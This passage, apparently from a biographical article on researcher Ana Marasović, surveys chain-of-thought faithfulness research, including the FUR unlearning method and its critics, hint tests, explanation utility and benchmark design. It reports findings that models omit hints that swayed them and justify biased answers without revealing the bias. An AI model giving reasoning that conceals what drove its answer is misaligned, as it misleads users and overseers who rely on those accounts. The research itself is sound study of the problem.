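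*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) built on this argument. Martin Tutek and Yonatan Belinkov, at the Technion in Israel, wrote it with Fateme Hashemi Chaleshtori and Marasović, at Utah. They distinguish contextual faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the reasoning text in front of the model, from parametric faithfulness, whether that text matches what the model has stored in its parameters and uses to answer. Deleting a sentence from the text tests only contextual faithfulness, since the same information may still be stored in the model's parameters.

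Their method, FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), removes the information from the parameters instead:

1. The model answers a question directly and again after writing a chain of thought. FUR uses only questions where the two answers agree, on the assumption that the model then reasons the same way both times.
2. A program splits the chain of thought into sentences. Each sentence with at least two content words, such as nouns, verbs or numbers, counts as a step.
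3. The researchers make the model unlearn one step. Five rounds of training lower the probability it gives to the step's content words, while a penalty discourages changes to its predictions on four steps from other questions. The training changes only one set of parameters in each layer, which earlier research had identified as a kind of memory.
4. They check that the step has become less probable and that the model still answers other questions as before.
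5. They ask the original question again, without a chain of thought, and see whether the answer has changed. Then they return to the original model and repeat the process with the next step.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, give an example from their own run of FUR. Asked for an object that refracts light, a model chose eyeglasses over mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets. One step of its reasoning was that eyeglasses are a great example of such an object. The model gave a different answer after unlearning that step, so the reasoning counts as faithful under FUR.

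There are two scores, one for the whole chain of thought and one for each step:

hard score = 1 if unlearning at least one step changes the answer, otherwise 0

soft score of step i = p(original answer) before unlearning − p(original answer) after unlearning step i

If unlearning a step lowers the probability of "eyeglasses" from 0.9 to 0.3, for instance, that step's soft score is 0.6. A negative score means the model became more confident without the step. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues also measure lost confidence step by step, but they corrupt the step in the text without changing the model's parameters.

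### Results and limits of FUR

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with roughly three to eight billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using up to 250 questions from each. When LLaMA-8B unlearned reasoning steps for questions from OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the steps' probability fell by 44.1% on average. The side effects looked small, as the model still gave the same answer to 97.7% of the other questions it was checked on, and its score on a general knowledge test went from 63.9 to 63.8.

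For comparison, they used one of Lanham and colleagues' contextual tests, in which another model inserts a mistake into one step of the written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, first with FUR and then with inserted mistakes.

| Question set | LLaMA-8B | LLaMA-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
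| OpenbookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

FUR changed more answers than the contextual tests in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues concluded that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness, but the true rate is unknown, so a higher number isn't necessarily more accurate. The largest exception is Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where FUR scored 22.2% and the contextual test scored 49.7%. Unlearning lowered the steps' probability by only 18.7% there, so FUR's low score may reflect weak unlearning more than unfaithful reasoning.

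Unlearning also changed the models' written reasoning. When the answer changed both with and without a chain of thought, a judge model classified the new reasoning as supporting a different answer from the old reasoning in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

To compare faithfulness with plausibility, the researchers sampled 100 questions and asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated only weakly with the soft scores, at 0.15. The steps that most influenced the model's answer were often not the ones people rated as most supportive, so readers can't reliably identify the important steps by how convincing they sound.

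Tutek and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper award for this work at EMNLP 2025. However, the method requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it to test most commercial models. The experiments cover only small models and multiple-choice questions in English, and long chains of thought would take a lot of computation to test because each step needs its own round of unlearning.

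An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the reasoning may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore call the hard score a lower bound on faithfulness, provided that the changes they see come from losing the targeted information.

### Answers that change for other reasons

Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested that condition. They repeated FUR with LLaMA-3 models on four of the five datasets and added two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence from the reasoning about another question. In the other, it unlearned the right step with its words shuffled, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary.

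With the 8B model, ordinary FUR changed 36.3% of answers. Unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 22.1%, and unlearning shuffled steps changed 24.7%. In the eyeglasses example, the model also changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

These figures are compatible with the small side effects that Tutek and colleagues reported, because one changed answer is enough to count toward the hard score. Suppose that unlearning a step changes 2% of unrelated answers. With eight steps in a chain of thought, the chance of at least one accidental change is about 15% if the changes are independent. In the procedure Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe, a change in any of the five rounds for a step also counts. Longer chains of thought did get higher hard scores in their experiments, and the control scores also rose.

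This is the most serious criticism of FUR so far. A changed answer is weak evidence that a particular chain of thought is faithful, and the hard score can't serve as a lower bound without a control. The difference between 36.3% and 22.1% still suggests that the content of the steps matters. That difference was much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model, perhaps because larger models have more ways to reach an answer. Subtracting the control isn't an exact correction, since some irrelevant sentences may disturb a model more than others. Bentham and colleagues had proposed a similar safeguard in 2024, a comparison with random parameters.

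### Hints that models don't mention

Other researchers have used FUR to question a popular test of chains of thought. The test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, its reasoning counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that three small models failed this test at least 80% of the time.

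Zaman and Srivastava then applied FUR to the failures where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of these chains of thought contained a step that FUR identified as faithful, across all tasks and types of hint. The rates were similar for Llama-3-8B in most settings and lower for gemma-3-4b. They concluded that leaving out a hint can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend using several measures together.

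Their evidence from FUR is now less secure, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that side effects of unlearning account for much of the same 3B model's high score. But Zaman and Srivastava also ran an experiment that involves no unlearning. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and inserted it into a prompt without the hint. This made the hinted answer more probable for all three models on all three tasks, so the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence.

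Evidence of unfaithfulness also comes from ordinary prompts without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which models justified biased answers without revealing the bias or used plainly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did this too, but less often.

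## Professor at the University of Utah since 2022

Marasović's post at Utah is her first as a professor. A few months after she arrived, AI2 gave her $100,000 for research on how a model could express uncertainty while explaining an answer. Her 2024 curriculum vitae lists her as director of the school's AI track since 2023. That year she won an ACL award for her work as a senior area chair, overseeing peer review for part of the conference.

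She leads the ANANAS research group and co-leads UtahNLP, the larger group it belongs to. Her doctoral student Fateme Hashemi Chaleshtori started in January 2023 and has worked on legal writing, on whether explanations help people, and on FUR. Nathan Stringham and Jacob Johnson started their doctorates in August 2023. Stringham has worked on chains of thought and on models' errors. Johnson, who had joined the group as an undergraduate, has written with Marasović about measuring the consistency of a model's answers.

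Marasović explains in *Contact/FAQ* that she meets every student individually each week, so she takes on at most one or two new bachelor's or master's students per semester. She usually chooses people who have done a solid project in one of her courses, which have included natural language processing (NLP), data mining, and methods for explaining individual predictions of neural networks. She also co-organized a 2024 workshop on teaching NLP.

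In November 2024 the university's One-U Responsible Artificial Intelligence Initiative (One-U RAI) chose her from 28 applicants as one of its first seven faculty fellows. The fellowship lasts three years and pays a quarter of a fellow's base salary, up to $75,000. In the announcement by One-U RAI (2024), Marasović argues for testing AI in "simulations where dynamic and complex interactions unfold over time" and where risks and accountability are evident, as they are in real decisions. A benchmark of separate questions can't show how an early mistake affects later choices. She planned to build a testbed to check whether language models, and her lab's methods for working with them, are ready to help students learn.

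As a fellow, she also co-mentors Mingjia Hu, a postdoctoral researcher who is developing an AI algebra tutor for middle schoolers. One-U RAI's *New Postdocs Will Advance Tutor Chatbots, Bionic Hands* (2025) still lists Marasović as an assistant professor. In September 2026, One-U RAI reported that she had received two teaching excellence awards and still described her as a faculty fellow.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

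An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help someone decide whether to accept the model's answer. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) studied how to test whether explanations help in practice, then ran such a test.

The aim is appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept a model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Counting how often people agree with wrong predictions is a poor measure, because they might have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues had proposed a better procedure in 2023, in which participants first answer unaided and then see the model's prediction. The researchers count how often a correct prediction leads people to fix a wrong answer, and how often people keep a right answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

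Such a study also needs a suitable task. Hashemi Chaleshtori and her co-authors set five criteria:

- Someone must have a use for the answer. CommonsenseQA, the source of the questions in CoS-E, fails because nobody needs to ask a computer what a waiter does at the end of a meal.
- The input must be realistic. In PubHealth, a model judges a health claim with the help of a professional fact-check of the same claim, which wouldn't exist for a new claim.
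- The task must take people some effort, or be one they do badly. Judging the sentiment of a 15-word laptop review is too easy for anyone to rely on a model.
- A mistake should have the potential to cause harm. This is essential for studying trust, which involves risk by definition.
- The model should be good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that it needs no human oversight.

They applied the first four criteria to 53 datasets from a website that Wiegreffe and Marasović had set up for research on explanations. Only 17 met the first three, and six of those involved more than low risk. Two of the six had problems with their data, which left four. Marasović's earlier experiments used datasets that fail these criteria, including CoS-E. Those datasets can still be useful for studying how a model works, but they can't show whether its explanations help people in real situations.

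The fifth criterion depends on the models available. On ContractNLI, a dataset for checking claims about non-disclosure agreements, the best published model had an average F1 of 59.6 on claims that a contract supports or contradicts. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, Flan-T5-3B, and reached 84.1, high enough for working with AI on this task to make sense. On EvidenceInference, a dataset with higher stakes, the same model reached only 48.5 across the three possible answers, so they judged it too weak to assist anyone.

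The researchers chose the contract task for their user studies. In the first study, participants made every decision themselves. They could reveal the model's prediction, but only after a delay, and then made a first guess. Next they saw an explanation and gave a final answer. The interface also made them wait at least 90 seconds before moving to the next step, to discourage them from copying the model. Collecting two separate answers let the researchers measure the explanation's effect separately from the prediction's.

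The explanations were either highlights in the contract or the training examples that had most influenced the prediction. Neither kind helped people make better decisions than they did with just the prediction and the model's confidence. Even when the predictions came without explanations, people couldn't use them to work faster without doing worse.

This is strong evidence against assuming that explanations help, but it comes from one task and one fairly small model. The researchers didn't test free-text explanations because the dataset had no human-written ones to train the model on. At AI2, Marasović had worked on reducing the need for such training data. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2022) used a few examples to teach models to explain their answers. People's plausibility ratings for the models' explanations averaged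 at most 51%, even with GPT-3, compared with 76% for human explanations.

In a second setup, another model selected the cases the AI could handle and passed only the rest to people. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found this more promising than having people review everything. The AI's explanations pointed to the correct evidence in the contract even when its answers were probably wrong, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Such explanations might therefore still help a reviewer find the relevant passage.

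Training a model to explain itself can also make it rely more on accidental patterns. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) fine-tuned models to produce human-style explanations along with their answers. This sometimes reduced the models' reliance on such patterns when training data was scarce, but tended to increase it when there was more data. The effect varied with the model and the content of the explanations.

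### Teaching people where models fail

Another way to reduce misplaced reliance is to teach people in advance which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues tested a procedure for this. A program groups the questions a model fails on and describes what each group has in common. The researchers turn each description into a guideline, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable, and teach it to users. The lessons made people more accurate at classifying images with a vision model's help, but not at answering questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, with GPT-3.5.

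In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated three possible reasons for the failure. The model's errors might have had no pattern worth teaching, the program might have missed the patterns, or accuracy might have been the wrong measure of success.

To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they used two quantities:

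coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, 24 of them on the test's 60 fraction problems. Coverage is 24%, and the error ratio, wrong answers divided by right ones, is 24/36, or about 0.67. A vaguer group such as "complex problems" might cover more errors but also include many questions the model gets right, so a warning about it would be less useful. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong.

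They used existing labels to form the groups. MMLU's questions have subject labels, and each of the 4,900 school math problems in MathCAMPS is labeled with one of 49 educational standards.

| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 5 (all subjects) | 100% |
| MMLU, health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
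| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

Patterns did exist, so their absence can't explain the earlier failure. The first row amounts to advice not to use GPT-3.5 for this kind of mathematics. The last two rows show how much the results depend on the model. Someone using GPT-4o had one pattern to learn, and avoiding it would have prevented only about a ninth of the model's errors.

The researchers then tested whether four automatic methods could find these known patterns. The simplest was to give GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and ask what they had in common. Mozannar and colleagues' method represents questions as vectors, groups similar ones, and has a language model describe each group. A judge model scored how well the descriptions matched the known patterns. The simple method scored higher in five of seven comparisons and tied in one. Adding the models' chains of thought gave no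 consistent benefit. Poor descriptions of the patterns may therefore be one reason the original lessons didn't help.

Whether the teaching appeared to work also depended on the measure. Judging it by accuracy would count it as a failure when a person correctly recognized that a model was likely to fail at a math problem but couldn't solve it either. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured how well people could use the patterns to predict whether the model would get a question right. In their user study, teaching improved these predictions but not the accuracy of people working with the model.

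The new measure is closer to what the lessons teach, so scores on it are easier to improve. Higher scores are valuable if people have an alternative to the model, such as a colleague or a calculator, but they don't establish that people make better decisions. The lessons can also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and any new model would need a new search for patterns, so the automatic step is very important.

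### Negation and tests written by models

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) built *CondaQA*, a reading comprehension benchmark of 14,182 questions about the implications of negated statements. Crowdworkers wrote questions about passages containing a negation, then edited each passage in three ways to test whether a model changes its answer when it should.

In an invented example, a passage says that a ferry did not carry cars in winter, and the question is whether a driver could have taken a car across in January. The answer is no. The edits might be:

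- A paraphrase says that in winter the ferry carried only foot passengers, and the answer is still no.
- A change of scope says that the ferry carried cars in winter, but not at night. The answer becomes yes.
- A reversal says that the ferry carried cars in winter, and the answer is again yes.

A model that answers "no" whenever the word "not" appears gets the original right but fails on the paraphrase and the change of scope. The benchmark's main measure is therefore consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the passage. This is much stricter than accuracy, since a model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four versions right only about 41% of the time. The best model in 2022 had a consistency of 42%, compared with 81% for people.

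Consistency, the share of question clusters a model answers entirely correctly, can be hard to compare between models because it also depends on accuracy. Suppose eight questions form two clusters of four, and two models each answer four questions correctly. If one model gets a whole cluster right, its consistency is 50%, while the other scores zero if it gets two right in each cluster. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) proposed also reporting how a model's consistency compares with what other models of equal accuracy could achieve. A model that scores 100% on this relative measure is as consistent as its accuracy allows. Applying the measure to published results sometimes changed which model was judged more consistent.

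Small edits also exposed weaknesses outside negation. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2024), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues tested more than 20 models of different sizes and designs. They found that larger models still had significant gaps on sets of minimally different examples and on tests of specific behaviors. They also found that some tests were inadequate, since not every test on unfamiliar data revealed anything about robustness, and the usual attacks with deliberately misleading inputs were easy to thwart. The results support Marasović's 2018 argument that benchmark scores can hide brittle behavior, although the models have since changed.

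Writing careful tests by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In Heidelberg, Marasović had generated training data automatically, and a few odd examples mattered little if a model could still learn from the rest. A benchmark has to meet a higher standard because each question affects the measurement. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examined whether language models could meet that standard. Alexander Gill, the first author, had joined the group as a master's student.

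Gill and colleagues had models generate new versions of CondaQA and of DROP, a benchmark on reasoning about quantities, and compared them with the human-written originals. The generated versions often followed the annotation guidelines and cost a fraction as much, but their questions were easier for language models to answer. Checking that each question is valid wouldn't reveal this problem, so a developer who used only the generated version could overestimate a model's ability. The comparison covers two reading benchmarks and doesn't rule out generating harder tests by other means.

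### Assistance with music and legal writing

Two other datasets from 2025 concern work that people would do with an AI assistant. Michael Clemens, a Utah doctoral student who began collaborating with the group in 2023, created one of them, *MixAssist*, with Marasović. It combines audio and language to support AI that helps people mix music, which involves balancing and adjusting separate tracks to make a finished recording.

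*BriefMe* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), which Marasović wrote with three co-authors, tests models on legal briefs, the documents in which lawyers set out their arguments to a court. Its benchmark has models summarize arguments, fill in missing ones and find relevant cases. The models were good at summarizing and at completing arguments with guidance, and even produced better headings than people had written. They did poorly at completing arguments under realistic conditions and at retrieving the right cases. They could therefore help a lawyer present an argument, but the lawyer would still have to do much of the work of finding support for it.
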